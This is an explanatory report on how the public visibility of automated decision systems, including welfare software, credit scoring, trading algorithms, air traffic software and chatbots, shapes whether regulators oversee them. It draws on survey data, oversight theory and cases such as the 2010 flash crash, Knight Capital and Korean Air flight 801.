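# How the public visibility of automated decisions affects whether they receive oversight

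## What makes an automated decision visible, and how much do people notice?

An automated decision system is software that makes, or strongly shapes, a decision about a person, a payment or an operation. Benefit offices use such systems to calculate payments, lenders use them to score applicants, and trading firms and air traffic centres run them all day. Some are much easier to notice than others. A chatbot user who gets a bad answer can post a screenshot, and thousands of people may see the mistake within hours. But if a benefits system gets a claimant's income wrong, the claimant receives an ordinary letter stating an amount, and may never learn that software calculated it or that it is wrong.

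Officials may check the automated systems people notice and neglect the rest, but this is hard to assess as stated. People can "notice" a system in quite different senses, and surveys of what the public knows are difficult to use as evidence of what it would object to.

The words "strongly shapes" matter in the definition because much consequential software never formally decides anything. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, restricts decisions that rest solely on automated processing and have serious effects on someone. A 2026 letter from DGDOO, a directorate of the Dutch interior ministry, describes how the Dutch data protection authority reads that rule. On that reading, software that only selects files for an official to review does not count as fully automated decision-making, provided that any serious consequence waits for meaningful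 human intervention. That may well be legally correct, but the software still determines whom an investigator examines, and a definition limited to full automation would exclude much of the software used to look for welfare fraud.

Oversight means checking by someone with the power to demand answers and to correct, stop or punish. Press coverage often comes before oversight but is not itself oversight, because newspapers have no such power. A paper by the Dutch authority, published by the Dutch senate (Eerste Kamer, 2025), describes how the two connect. Elected representatives set limits, and agencies disclose the algorithms they run within those limits. Audit offices, ombudsmen and the media then investigate and report back to the representatives or the public. These later steps depend on disclosure, because an auditor cannot examine a system that nobody has mentioned. Political scientists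 distinguish fire-alarm oversight, which starts only when somebody complains, from police-patrol oversight, which looks for faults routinely.

Five kinds of automated system differ enough to be worth comparing. Trading algorithms buy and sell on financial markets, often faster than a person could follow. Air traffic software tracks aircraft and warns when two are likely to pass too close to each other. Credit scoring turns a person's borrowing record into a number that lenders use to approve, refuse or price a loan. Welfare systems check who qualifies for a benefit, calculate payments and select claimants for investigation. Chatbots answer questions in conversation. They are a borderline case under the definition because they mostly produce text on request, but few automated systems have received as much attention.

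### Three senses of "visible"

Public visibility, or salience, is how much attention a system gets from the press, voters and politicians. Visibility to those affected is whether a person can tell that a system acted on them and trace a harm to it. Visibility to supervisors is whether an official body has the records, data and staff to see what a system does, whatever the public knows. A system can have any of these without the others:

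- Nine in ten UK residents have heard of police facial recognition, but someone walking past a camera cannot tell whether software compared their face with a watchlist.
- Few passengers ever think about the software that helps to keep aircraft apart, while aviation authorities have the records and the engineers to examine it.
- A US lender that turns down an applicant must send an adverse action notice, a letter stating the main reasons, even though the scoring system behind the refusal seldom makes the news.
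- Most UK residents have heard of large language models (LLMs), the technology behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, yet in early 2025 UK law required nobody to test the underlying models regularly for safety risks.

The hardest part is often tracing a harm to the automated decision that caused it. PPC Land's *Most Dutch people do not know their rights when algorithms decide*, a trade-press account of research for the Dutch data protection authority, describes a man named Jason who waited years for social housing without being invited to a viewing. When he eventually asked to see the data held on him, he learned that software had miscalculated his income and dropped him at the first, automated stage of selection. Until then, the error had looked to him like bad luck. In a letter to the Eerste Kamer, the government explained that Dutch administrative law obliges an agency to give sound reasons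 for a decision and lets the recipient object and appeal. But those rights start from a decision, and Jason had never received one.

Regulators can also be unaware of an automated system because the organisation running it has lost track of it. When the Dutch authority surveyed 1,600 companies, most were not entirely sure whether they used algorithms to process personal data, according to Security Management's *Privacywaakhond gaat bedrijfsleven helpen bij gebruik algoritmes*. Those that did use them often could not say what kind. A regulator who asks such a company for a list of its systems will get an unreliable one, even if the company answers honestly.

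### What people have heard of

The most detailed evidence on public visibility in the UK comes from *How do people feel about AI?*, a survey that the Ada Lovelace Institute ran with the Alan Turing Institute in October and November 2024. Survey respondents came from a panel whose organisers choose members at random instead of taking volunteers. Of the 5,650 panel members invited, 3,513 took part, 222 of them by telephone, so the sample includes people who do not use the internet.

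Among these respondents, 93% had heard of driverless cars, 90% of facial recognition in policing and 61% of LLMs. Only 24% had heard of AI that assesses how likely someone is to repay a loan, and only 18% had heard of AI that assesses eligibility for welfare benefits such as Universal Credit, the main UK benefit for people on low incomes.

This ranking has little to do with how many people the technology affects. Driverless cars were not part of everyday life in the UK in 2024, whereas software for assessing loans and benefits was already in use. The uses with high scores are the ones the media talk about. The low scores had not risen significantly since the first wave of the survey in 2022/23, even though public services had adopted more of these tools. The researchers asked about personal experience only for LLMs, which 40% had used, and mental health chatbots, which 7% had used. They didn't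 ask about it for the other uses because people would probably struggle to say whether, for instance, AI had played a part in their loan decision.

DSIT (2026), a newer and larger survey by the UK's science and technology ministry, asked 30,698 people about their awareness and use of AI between November 2025 and March 2026. It found that 97% were at least aware of AI and 56% had used a tool that generates text or speech in the previous three months. These figures don't measure awareness of automated decisions. The question about use covered things people operate themselves, such as digital assistants, image generators and robot vacuum cleaners, so someone whose benefit claim had been assessed by an algorithm could truthfully answer that they had not used AI. Nearly everyone can be aware of AI while only 18% are aware of its use in welfare.

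Results from Sweden point the same way. *Can Automation Increase Quality of Government?*, by Sundberg, Wihlborg and Denk, uses a national postal and online survey from late 2024 with 1,801 respondents. In it, 76.9% said they were not aware that computers make some decisions in the public sector. That is striking because the question itself told respondents this and invited them to say they knew it. It is more striking because nearly every Swedish adult files a tax declaration each year, and the tax agency has steadily automated its checks and final decisions. A recent rule change even lets the agency leave out the name of a decision-maker when the decision is automatic.

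The Dutch research came closer to measuring how visible automated decisions are to the people they affect. In April 2025 the research firm Invior described six everyday situations to 1,480 people and asked how likely it was that an algorithm processing personal data was behind each. PPC Land reports that 87% thought it probable for advertisements that follow a person around after a web search, and 68% for chatbots in online shops. The share was 39% for a run of rejections from large employers and 36% for a housing applicant in Jason's position. Only 15% of the people Invior approached completed the questionnaire, so the exact percentages deserve some caution, but the gap between advertising and housing is too wide for the low response rate to explain. People recognise an algorithm much more often when it shows them something than when it withholds something.

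### Concern among people who had not heard

If worry about a technology simply followed from hearing about it, welfare software would cause little of it. The Ada Lovelace Institute asked about both, and the two hardly go together:

| Use of AI | Had heard of it | Concerned about it |
|---|---|---|
| Driverless cars | 93% | 75% |
| Facial recognition in policing | 90% | 39% |
| General-purpose LLMs | 61% | 47% |
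| Mental health chatbots | 25% | 63% |
| Robotic care assistants | 24% | 58% |
| Assessing welfare eligibility | 18% | 59% |

The last row shows that 18% of the public had heard of welfare AI and 59% were worried about it. Even if everyone who had heard of it was worried, at least 41% of the public were worried about a use they had not heard of before the interview. The true share is probably higher, because people who already knew of this use were more likely than others to think that its benefits outweigh their concerns. Concern also rose from 44% in 2022/23 to 59%, while awareness barely changed.

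One reading is that a good deal of worry goes unvoiced. People have views about how the state should treat claimants, and they apply those views to welfare software once someone tells them about it. Until then, they have no reason to complain to a member of parliament or a newspaper. If so, a lack of complaints about a back-office system is poor evidence that the public would be content with it.

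Alternatively, the interview itself may have produced the worry. *How does the public feel about Artificial Intelligence (AI)?*, by NatCen, which did the fieldwork, gives the order of questions. Respondents first saw a definition of AI, and then for each use said whether they knew of it, how beneficial it seemed and how much it concerned them. Someone who has just learned that AI may assess benefit claims, and is immediately asked how concerning that is, may well answer "fairly" out of general wariness. Researchers commonly describe the technology first. In *Automation scenarios* (2024), Kaun, Larsson and Masso presented three scenarios to respondents in Estonia, Germany and Sweden to make automated decisions more accessible. Most people could not answer without some description, but providing one means that researchers learn only what people think once informed. They cannot learn whether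 anyone would have raised the subject unprompted, or how it would rank beside late payments and long telephone queues.

Still, the answers vary too systematically to be mere politeness towards an interviewer. NatCen's *BSA 42 Artificial intelligence* reports that people with authoritarian views are more positive about welfare AI than people with libertarian views. In Sweden, Sundberg and colleagues found that 76.6% of respondents accepted computers making decisions about tax declarations, while 71.5% rejected them for income support, although most had not known that either might happen. They seem to have been judging the kind of decision more than the software. Income support depends on personal circumstances, and about three-quarters of the Swedish sample expected computers to take less account of people's situations. UK respondents had a similar objection. When asked to pick their concerns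 about welfare AI from a list, 60% chose its failure to account for individual differences, and the same share chose overreliance on the technology.

Australians make a similar distinction. OAIC's *Digital technologies* reports a 2026 survey of 1,504 adults by the national privacy regulator. In it, 37% found it acceptable for customer service chatbots to use personal information, and 25% found this acceptable for automated decisions on matters such as loans and benefits. The survey also found that 79% wanted organisations to tell them when AI is in use, up from 71% in 2023.

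The rise from 44% to 59% is less certain than the level of concern. Modhvadia's slides, *How do people feel about AI?*, show that the first UK wave split 17 uses of AI among respondents in Great Britain, whereas the second asked everyone about eight uses and added Northern Ireland. The Ada Lovelace Institute treats comparisons between the waves as indicative rather than conclusive. It reports that concern rose for all six uses that appear in both waves, while NatCen reports a rise for five, with driverless cars as the exception, but the two organisations agree on the welfare figures.

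Some of the rise may also reflect growing pessimism about AI in general. King's College London's *Over 40% of people are limiting AI use* reports that 48% of UK adults saw more risks than benefits in AI in October 2023, and 52% did in June 2026. That increase of four points in almost three years is much slower than the fifteen-point rise in two years, so general pessimism is unlikely to explain all of it. However, the questions and dates differ, so subtracting one trend from the other would not show how much it explains.

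People's actions after a bad decision are better evidence of unvoiced grievances than what they tell an interviewer. In the Dutch research, according to PPC Land, 19% of respondents said an organisation had made an adverse decision about them without being able to explain why. Some of these decisions may not have involved software. Of the respondents who reported one, 44% complained to the organisation, 5% contacted the data protection authority (about 1% of all respondents), and 39% complained to nobody. Among those who complained to nobody, 31% did not know they could complain and 27% did not know where or how.

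## How can oversight arise with public attention, and without it?

Many of the Dutch respondents who got no explanation for a decision did not complain to anyone, but governments design much of their oversight to start with a complaint. Political scientists have argued since the 1980s about how well that design works. Although they mostly had US agencies and large companies in mind, their theories lead to fairly definite but conflicting predictions about which automated systems officials will check.

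### Why legislators wait for complaints

In the early 1980s, many scholars thought the US Congress neglected its duty to supervise federal agencies, because its committees seemed to do little routine inspection. In *Congressional Oversight Overlooked*, McCubbins and Schwartz (1984) replied that Congress had chosen another method, which they called "fire alarm" oversight. Congress sets up procedures that let citizens and organised groups challenge an agency, then waits for them to do so. Under routine inspection, or "police patrol" oversight, legislators check a sample of agency decisions. They waste much of their effort because most of those decisions turn out to be fine, and the sample is small enough to miss many real faults.

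Waiting for complaints suits legislators for several reasons. The complainants do most of the work of finding the fault. Statutes are often vague about what an agency must achieve, and Congress learns from complaints which cases its supporters regard as violations. Legislators also get more credit this way, since they can expect little thanks for fixing a problem that nobody had noticed.

Oversight that relies on complaints can work even when nobody complains. *Fire Alarms and Democratic Accountability* (Cameron and Gordon, 2021) explains that officials who expect a complaint may behave well to avoid it. The paper cites a similar argument by the political scientist R. Douglas Arnold that legislators avoid votes a future challenger could use against them, even if voters are paying no attention at the time. An agency might therefore run an obscure automated system carefully because its managers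 fear a scandal. When deterrence succeeds, there are no complaints to record, so the influence of attention is hard to measure.

All of this assumes that someone notices the harm. That is a reasonable assumption for a trade association whose lawyers read every draft rule, but much less so for a benefit claimant or a housing applicant like Jason. The theory can apply to such people only if the legislature gives them information as well as a right to complain. Adverse action notices provide such information, which gives a refused applicant something specific to dispute.

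People who do notice can still be unreliable. Cameron and Gordon discuss Canice Prendergast's work on the clients of public agencies, who complain when an official wrongly refuses them a benefit but not when an official wrongly grants one. So a system that overpays claimants will attract few complaints until the agency asks for the money back. Cameron and Gordon also describe a model of appeal courts in which the higher court learns to ignore the dissents of a judge who dissents too readily. In their own analysis of elections, an alarm from a challenger is very informative to voters if they can verify it with almost no effort. A chatbot's bad answer is easy to verify because a reporter who hears about it can ask the chatbot the same question. Checking a benefit calculation, however, requires income records that usually only the claimant and the agency have.

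Later research suggests that Congress patrols more than the 1984 article might suggest. According to MacDonald and McGrath (2016), committees spend considerable resources monitoring agencies, and also answer alarms in ways that make them look good to constituents. Selin (2023), in *Keeping tabs on the executive*, found that Congress oversees the executive much more often, and in more ways, than scholars had thought. Part of the disagreement is about what counts as oversight, since Selin treats it as a series of actions that serve partly as symbols and signals. The stricter definition used here excludes hearings that nobody could follow with a correction or penalty. Still, Feinstein, in *Congress in the Administrative State*, argues that congressional oversight significantly affects what agencies do, although Congress is poorly designed to provide it.

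The last step, when individual legislators decide whether to intervene, is the least understood. Hall and Miler (2008) pointed out that scholars knew far less about when legislators do this than about the procedures that allow it. The existence of a procedure also doesn't settle whether delegating to experts is safe. In *Learning from Oversight*, Lupia and McCubbins (1994) modeled when legislators can cope with an agency that knows more than they do, and when delegating to it means giving up control. Both outcomes are possible, so it is worth asking whether the people who receive complaints about a particular system could learn enough to act on them.

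### Quiet politics

Pepper Culpepper's theory of quiet politics is about who writes the rules, whereas fire-alarm theory is about how officials learn that rules have been broken. The main finding of *Business Power and Democratic Politics* (Culpepper, 2010), a chapter of his book on corporate takeovers in Europe and Japan, is that "business power goes down as political salience goes up". When few voters follow an issue, ministers depend on companies for expertise and have little electoral reason to resist them. When many voters care, politicians also listen to other groups and worry about appearing to favour business.

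Financial rules fit this description well. Ramanna, in *Thin Political Markets*, argues that corporate managers shape accounting standards largely unopposed, because they have the expertise and the public is barely aware of the subject. Pagliari and Young, in *The Interest Ecology of Finance*, found that few people or groups from outside business take part in consultations on financial regulation. If this pattern holds for algorithmic trading, then trading firms and exchanges should have an unusually large say in how regulators supervise it.

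Culpepper (2021), in *Quiet Politics in Tumultuous Times*, restates the theory for a period of loud populist politics. He argues that backroom deals survive, but that populist attacks on experts and elites weaken the deference that made the deals easy. He also argues that voters influence a government only when it thinks they are watching, and that they watch through the media. Their attention is limited, so this pressure reaches only a few issues, which editors choose for their appeal to an audience. That appeal may have little to do with the issues' importance. The pressure also weakens when people get their news from sources that cover entirely different stories. A scandal about an automated system might then reach millions of people but not the voters a minister is worried about.

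But salience may not be an independent cause. Morgan and Ibsen (2021), in *Quiet Politics and the power of business*, argue that people create it through agenda-setting power and mobilisation from below. They note that in March 2014 only 13% of British adults named Europe among their top three election concerns, yet within a few years Brexit dominated British politics. In Switzerland, revelations about managers' pay after the airline Swissair collapsed in 2001 led to a popular initiative against "fat-cat" salaries. In 2013, 67.9% of voters approved it despite business opposition.

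If campaigners made these issues salient, public concern alone does not fully explain what followed. Businesses can also make an issue salient, so public attention can weaken a rule as well as strengthen it. Morgan and Ibsen describe Eileen Keller's research on German banks, which campaigned publicly against EU capital requirements by presenting them as a threat to lending to small firms. The EU loosened the requirements.

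Culpepper accepts that context affects salience but denies that salience is entirely constructed. He says voters in most places care about immigration, executive pay and income tax, even if their interest rises and falls. Voters have no such lasting interest in software that assesses benefits, but the underlying question of whether the state treats poor people fairly can interest them quickly once somebody describes it, as the UK survey answers on welfare AI suggest. Both sides are probably partly right. The order of events in each case therefore needs checking, because a parliamentary inquiry often generates the coverage that later seems to explain it.

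Low public attention can lead to capture, in which a regulator comes to serve the industry it regulates, but it does not always do so. In *Contemporary Regulatory Policy*, Eisner, Worsham and Ringquist (2006) describe a classic example of capture, the US Interstate Commerce Commission, which set railway rates. Farmers who shipped goods by rail once kept pressure on the commission. When they lost political power and public attention to the subject faded, the commission turned to the railways for support, and from 1920 it enforced minimum rates meant to keep them profitable. Eisner, Worsham and Ringquist doubt that this happens often in newer fields such as workplace safety and pollution. Agencies in those fields regulate the whole economy instead of one industry, and advocacy groups can challenge them in court.

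The theory also needs some adjusting to fit automated systems, because the state runs many of them itself. In welfare, the organised insider is often an agency that wants to save money, perhaps with a software contractor, while the people who lose out are claimants who do not know one another. In air traffic control, airlines have strong reasons to want aircraft kept apart, so rules written with their help and without public attention could still be strict.

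### Salience combined with complexity

Culpepper's theory mostly ranks issues from quiet to noisy. In 1986 the political scientist William Gormley combined salience with technical complexity and named four common patterns of regulatory politics, each with its own participants, ways of choosing and pathologies. In board room politics, company managers and specialist officials settle complex matters that the public ignores. In operating room politics, the public is watching but the matter still needs specialists. Hearing room politics covers prominent issues that politicians, campaigners and journalists can all argue about. Street-level politics covers simple, obscure matters that junior officials handle case by case. Applied to automated systems, the scheme looks roughly like this:

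| Pattern | Salience | Complexity | Likely failure | Systems that usually fit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Board room | Low | High | Rules favour the firms that supply the expertise | Trading algorithms, air traffic software, credit scoring |
| Operating room | High | High | Experts promise action that outsiders cannot evaluate | Chatbots, as regards the safety of the underlying models |
| Hearing room | High | Low | Politicians adopt popular measures that miss the fault | Chatbots, as regards conversations with children |
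| Street-level | Low | Low | Offices treat people wrongly and nobody outside looks | Welfare systems |

The failures in the table are inferred from who is likely to take part, not taken from Gormley's own list of pathologies, and some of the placings are debatable. Each placing depends on the complexity of the question in dispute, which can be much simpler than the software. Anyone can understand that an agency has used the wrong income for a claimant. A statistical model that ranks claimants by their risk of fraud is harder to understand, so disputes about it belong nearer the board room. Credit scoring divides in a similar way, since the formula is hard to follow but it is easy to understand that a debt was recorded against the wrong person.

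A scandal could also move a welfare system from street-level to hearing room politics within weeks, and ordinary people would be able to join the argument. In an earlier article, *Policy, Politics, and Public Utility Regulation*, Gormley (1983) expected citizen groups to be effective when issues were not technically complex. He distinguished them from "proxy advocates", state officials such as an attorney general or a consumer counsel who speak for the public. If trading algorithms became notorious, citizen groups would probably have little to say about the details, and a proxy advocate or someone similar would have to turn any public pressure into workable rules.

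Morgan and Ibsen observe that technical issues are less likely to become noisy, so salience and complexity are not wholly separate. We would therefore expect few systems in the operating room row, where both are high. Chatbots are an exception, perhaps because millions of people use them without needing to understand how they work.

### From an error to a complaint

Fire-alarm oversight of an automated decision depends on a chain of events. The system makes an error. The person affected notices that the result is wrong and blames the system rather than bad luck or their own mistake. They complain to someone with the power to act, and that authority then acts. If any of these steps doesn't happen, the fault remains.

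A complaint is not enough to secure accountability. In *Accountable Artificial Intelligence*, Busuioc (2020) divides accountability into information, explanation and the possibility of consequences, so an authority must know what happened, be able to question those responsible and be able to impose a remedy or sanction. Public bodies mostly use algorithms to inform a human decision, so Busuioc argues that an examiner has to look at both the software's output and what the official did with it. The fault could lie in either, and the person affected usually has no access to them.

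A large number of errors can produce very few complaints. Suppose, purely for illustration, that a system makes one million decisions and gets 1% of them wrong, which is 10,000 errors. If 20% of the people affected notice the error, that is 2,000 people. If 10% of them blame the system, that leaves 200, and if 5% of those complain, the authority receives 10 complaints and nobody reports the other 9,990 errors.

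The assumed complaint rate matches the share of Dutch respondents with an unexplained decision who contacted the data protection authority. If the rate were 44%, the share who contacted the organisation itself, the organisation would receive 88 complaints and the authority might still receive almost none.

Because the rates multiply, a change at one step has a proportional effect on the total. Each row below changes the starting case in one respect, again with invented figures:

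| Change | Notice | Blame the system | Complain | Complaints |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 20% | 10% | 5% | 10 |
| Letters give the data used and the reasons | 80% | 50% | 5% | 200 |
| The press covers the system | 20% | 40% | 10% | 80 |
| Complaining becomes easier | 20% | 10% | 20% | 40 |

Visibility to the people affected helps them discover errors. For example, a letter that states the income used lets a claimant spot a wrong figure and see where it came from. Public visibility helps later, when someone already suspects that a decision was wrong. They may connect it with a system in the news, feel less alone and complain, and an authority may take the complaint more seriously. But press coverage does little for people who cannot tell that anything went wrong, and errors that nobody notices lead to no valid complaints.

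Coverage can also prompt complaints from people whose cases were decided correctly. If one in a thousand of the 990,000 such people in the example complains by mistake, the authority receives 990 unfounded complaints alongside the 10 valid ones. An official who checked a few dozen of these and found nothing wrong could reasonably conclude that the system works. This form of the "crying wolf" problem arises even if every complainant is sincere.

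If supervisors can see the decisions themselves, oversight can skip the steps in the chain before the point where an authority must act. An auditor who draws 2,000 of the million files at random should expect to find 20 errors. The number would usually fall between about 11 and 29, which is enough to estimate an error rate of around 1%. Ten complaints cannot support such an estimate, because they might equally come from a system with 100 errors whose victims complain more readily. The audit also finds errors in people's favour, which they have little reason to complain about. An auditor who only wants to know whether errors exist would have about a 95% chance of finding at least one in 300 files.

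However, 1,980 of the 2,000 files should turn out to be correct, as McCubbins and Schwartz would have warned. If each file takes two hours, the audit needs 4,000 hours of work, or about two and a half full-time staff for a year. At €50 an hour, that comes to €200,000, or 20 cents for each of the million decisions. The auditor must also have a legal right to the files, and the agency must have kept them. With complaints, the people the system has wronged bear much of the burden of finding errors, which is partly why complaints look cheap to a government.

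Finding one official's mistake reveals little about other officials' decisions, but a programming fault repeats itself, so an auditor who traces one error to its cause may uncover thousands. Ten complaints could also expose the fault if they reached a single person who recognised the common cause. They would achieve much less if they were spread over several offices and each was treated as bad luck.

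Audits are poor at finding rare errors. If a system makes only 10 errors in a million decisions, an audit of 2,000 files has about a 2% chance of finding any of them, even if each error makes someone lose their home. The victims would certainly notice, and if half of them blamed the system and complained, the authority would have five serious cases to investigate. A random sample can also miss a fault confined to a small group. If the system wrongly refused all 500 members of a group, the same audit would include one of their files on average, with roughly a one-in-three chance of including none. Deliberately taking more files from such groups helps, but only if the auditor has thought of them.

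An audit also requires a way to determine the right answer independently of the system. Busuioc describes how predictive policing software can influence the data used to check it. If the software wrongly labels an area as high in crime, the police go there and make more arrests, which then seem to confirm the prediction. An auditor who compared predictions with arrests would conclude that the software was accurate.

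### Three rival predictions

The simplest prediction is that oversight requires public attention. If legislators wait for alarms and business dominates obscure rule-making, systems that few people think about should go largely unchecked, except where their owners want strict rules for their own reasons. Steady supervision of an obscure system would be evidence against this prediction, but not conclusive evidence, because earlier attention may have created the supervisor. *Public Attention and Statutory Delegation of Executive-Branch Policymaking Discretion*, a study of US statutes, found that lasting public concern with an issue is associated with tighter limits on agencies' discretion and with agencies designed to be more insulated. After accounting for that long-run concern, it found that attention at the time of the statute predicts little or nothing more. The strong version of the prediction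 is therefore that officials oversee a system only if it has public attention now, and the weaker version is that attention from a disaster decades ago may be enough.

A bolder prediction is that public attention is sufficient, so that once enough people watch a system, officials will find and correct its faults. A system that stayed in the news for years while its errors continued would be strong evidence against this prediction. The prediction may fail because, as Cameron and Gordon argue, politicians may take popular steps that they know will not work when voters can see their actions but not the results. Researchers can use experiments on scandal coverage to test how people respond to a failure, but they need records of official action to find out whether anybody corrected it.

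The third view is that standing institutions matter more than public attention. If so, the best predictor of oversight would be whether some body already has the records, powers and staff to examine a system, and attention would mainly affect how fast that body acts. A law without an active enforcer would not be enough, so New York City's law on hiring software would be judged by what its enforcers do. Evidence that well-equipped supervisors repeatedly did nothing until newspapers covered a problem would count against this view. The railway commission is already a difficult case for it, because the commission outlasted public interest in its work and ended up protecting the companies it was supposed to control.

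## Why are trading algorithms and air traffic software supervised when few people think about them?

Trading algorithms and air traffic software are rarely in the news for long, but both have specialist regulators and compulsory controls, and officials investigate when something goes wrong. Much of this work continues in quiet years, so the strong claim that oversight depends on current public attention is hard to defend. Still, supervisors have missed faults they had the means to find, and many of the rules date from the months after a disaster.

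### How trading algorithms interact

A trading algorithm is a program that decides what to buy or sell, at what price, when, or on which exchange. An investor with a large holding to sell may use an execution algorithm, which divides the order into small pieces to hide its size from other traders. Market-making algorithms quote buying and selling prices and earn the difference. Brokers also use routing software to choose an exchange for each order. All these programs react to prices and volumes that the others help produce, so a badly designed one can disturb a whole market.

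In the "flash crash" of 6 May 2010, the Dow Jones index fell by nearly 1,000 points and then recovered to end the day 348 points down, according to MarketWatch's *SEC, CFTC blame algorithm for flash crash* (2010). Extracts from the official report, published by the trading website TraderPlanet, show that share and futures indices already down more than 4% fell another 5–6% within minutes, and that more than 20,000 trades in over 300 securities went through at prices far from those of a few moments earlier.

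The report came from staff of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US share trading, and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates futures. They traced the fall to an investor that used an execution algorithm to sell 75,000 futures contracts on the S&P 500 index, worth about $4.1 billion. The algorithm was set to sell contracts equal to 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price.

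This rule is less cautious than it sounds, because volume can rise without new buyers. If 100,000 contracts change hands in one minute, the algorithm sells 9,000 in the next. If fast traders then double the volume by passing the same contracts among themselves, it sells 18,000. The staff found much the same pattern in the real data, where high-frequency traders traded more than 27,000 contracts in 14 seconds but ended up with only about 200 more than they started with. Regulators concluded that heavy trading does not necessarily mean a market can absorb more selling (reprinted on the blog Misunderstood Finance, 2010).

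The futures exchange's software helped to stop the fall, acting faster than any complaint could have. It automatically paused trading for five seconds, and prices began to recover.

Regulators also moved quickly by the standards of official inquiries. The SEC (2010) and CFTC announced a review the same day, and their staff published preliminary findings twelve days later. The full findings followed on 30 September, according to CFTC's *Staff Report on May 6, 2010 Market Events*. But regulators missed the alleged role of Navinder Sarao, who traded from his parents' house in London. In 2015 US authorities charged him with adding to the selling pressure that day by placing large orders that he meant to cancel. Officials had detailed trading records, but they needed a tip from another trader to point them towards him.

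### The market access rule and Knight Capital

The crash led to some of the rules that followed, but not all of them. Within five weeks of it, the SEC had approved five-minute trading pauses for large individual stocks whose prices moved too fast. The SEC adopted the market access rule in November 2010, but had proposed it that January, almost four months before the crash, because some brokers were letting clients send orders to exchanges without any checks. The crash may have made that rule easier to adopt.

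Under the rule, brokers must run automatic checks on orders before they reach an exchange. The checks should block an order that exceeds a firm's credit limit, for example. According to the law firm Seward & Kissel, which quotes the rule's purpose, the aim is to stop a broker from endangering its own finances, other traders or the wider financial system.

Knight Capital, a large US broker, broke the rule on 1 August 2012. It had installed new code in its order router but failed to copy it to one of eight servers. This activated an old function on that server, which kept sending orders because it no longer detected when customers' orders had been filled. According to the SEC's order, while handling 212 small customer orders, the router sent millions of orders into the market over 45 minutes and made more than 4 million trades in 154 stocks. At one point, staff made the problem worse by removing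 the new code from the seven servers where it worked. Knight ended up owning about $3.5 billion of some shares and owing about $3.15 billion of others, and it lost over $460 million closing those positions.

Knight had a chance to catch the fault before the market opened, when one of its systems sent staff 97 automated emails that mentioned the router and identified an error. The SEC noted in its announcement of the charges that Knight had not designed these messages as alerts and did not act on them that day. The emails later gave investigators a good record of the failure.

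The SEC fined Knight $12 million in October 2013, in the first case it had brought under the rule. The fine was about 2.6% of what the firm had already lost. The Los Angeles Times' *Knight Capital’s massive trading error results in $12-million SEC fine* (2013) reported that the loss pushed Knight to the edge of bankruptcy. Other brokers therefore had a strong reason to check their software even if they expected no inspection. Part of what looks like effective supervision in trading is probably firms protecting themselves from such losses. A firm that runs a faulty algorithm often loses money the same morning, whereas a welfare agency that underpays claimants saves money until somebody notices.

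### Testing, kill switches and retreats

Knight's failure was one of several in 2012 and 2013, including serious breakdowns at exchanges. The SEC responded in November 2014 with Regulation SCI (systems compliance and integrity), which applies to exchanges, clearing houses and some other trading platforms. They must test their important systems, review them every year, keep backups and tell the SEC promptly about serious disruptions. The SEC had run a voluntary programme of this kind since 1989, so the failures helped turn an existing practice into a legal duty.

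Regulation SCI does not cover brokers such as Knight. In 2023 the SEC proposed extending it to the largest brokers, but withdrew the proposal in June 2025.

The EU regulates trading firms as well as exchanges. Since January 2018, firms have had to test an algorithm away from the live market before using it, and have a "kill" function that can immediately cancel all their unfilled orders. Their monitoring systems must raise an alert within five seconds of a problem. Firms must also assess their own controls each year and keep records that their national regulator can demand. Knight's 45-minute failure shows that a firm needs a way to stop its software before staff understand the fault.

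In 2015, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) proposed Regulation AT, which would have required some automated traders in US futures to register and would have set standards for testing and risk controls. Its most disputed provision would have let the agency inspect an algorithm's source code without a subpoena. Trading firms objected strongly. The CFTC softened the proposal in 2016 and withdrew it in 2020, adopting broad principles for exchanges instead.

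This is close to what Culpepper's theory of quiet politics predicts, since hardly any voters knew that the proposal existed. But the firms' objection had some merit, because trading code is valuable and a government database of it would have been a tempting target for thieves. Exchanges also kept their own controls, so the market was still supervised even though the CFTC gave up a way of looking inside trading firms.

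Some routine checking has continued. In August 2025 the UK's Financial Conduct Authority published a review of algorithmic trading controls at a group of firms and found room for improvement at some of them. The regulator chose to conduct the review, which makes it an example of police-patrol oversight.

### How aviation authorities find faults

Air traffic software is harder to supervise because regulators cannot wait for a fault to cause a collision, so they try to find faults before the software goes into use. In software assurance, engineers work out how a system could fail and write requirements to guard against each danger. They then have to show, with tests and documents, that the software meets those requirements.

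In the UK, NATS (En Route) plc (NERL) controls aircraft flying between airports, and the Civil Aviation Authority (CAA) approves its procedures for managing safety. NERL must notify the CAA of significant changes to its systems, and the CAA decides which to audit. Figures in the CAA's *Independent Review of NATS (En Route) Plc's Flight Planning System Failure* (2024) show that NERL sent 306 notifications from 2020 to 2023 and the CAA audited 93 of them (about 30%). That is a lot of inspection for software that passengers never see, although it leaves most changes to the company's own checks.

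Once a system is in use, much of the information about it comes from staff. UK and EU law requires controllers, pilots and engineers to report certain kinds of incident, generally within 72 hours. Confidential schemes collect reports from people who might otherwise keep quiet about their own mistakes. NASA, the US space agency, runs one such scheme because it has no power to punish anyone. It removes names from the reports, and the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) generally waives penalties for unintentional violations that people report within ten days.

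These schemes help with identifying a fault and reporting it to the right place, the step at which most complaints about benefits or housing software would fail. A controller knows what a radar display should look like, which system produced it and where to send a report. The people who work with the software can see its faults every day even when the public is barely aware of it.

After a serious accident, independent investigators take over, in the US from the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB). The board can demand evidence but can only recommend changes, so another body has to require them. The Department of Transportation must at least answer the recommendations in writing within 90 days.

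### The disabled warning at Guam

On 6 August 1997, Korean Air flight 801 hit a hill while approaching the airport in Guam, a US territory, killing 228 of the 254 people on board. Air traffic control at Guam had a minimum safe altitude warning system, software that alerts a controller when an aircraft is dangerously low, but the FAA had deliberately disabled it over most of the area around the airport.

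The FAA disabled the warning because it doubted the system's reliability, according to its summary of the accident, *Boeing 747-300*. Controllers learn to ignore an alarm that keeps going off for no reason, so disabling it may have seemed sensible. The NTSB mainly blamed the captain's handling of the approach and the other crew members' failure to check it, but it listed the FAA's disabling of the warning and inadequate management of the system as contributing causes. The agency's quality assurance for the system was also inadequate, according to the findings reproduced in the FAA's *KAL801 Findings* (2022). If the software had been working as intended, a controller could have warned the crew in time.

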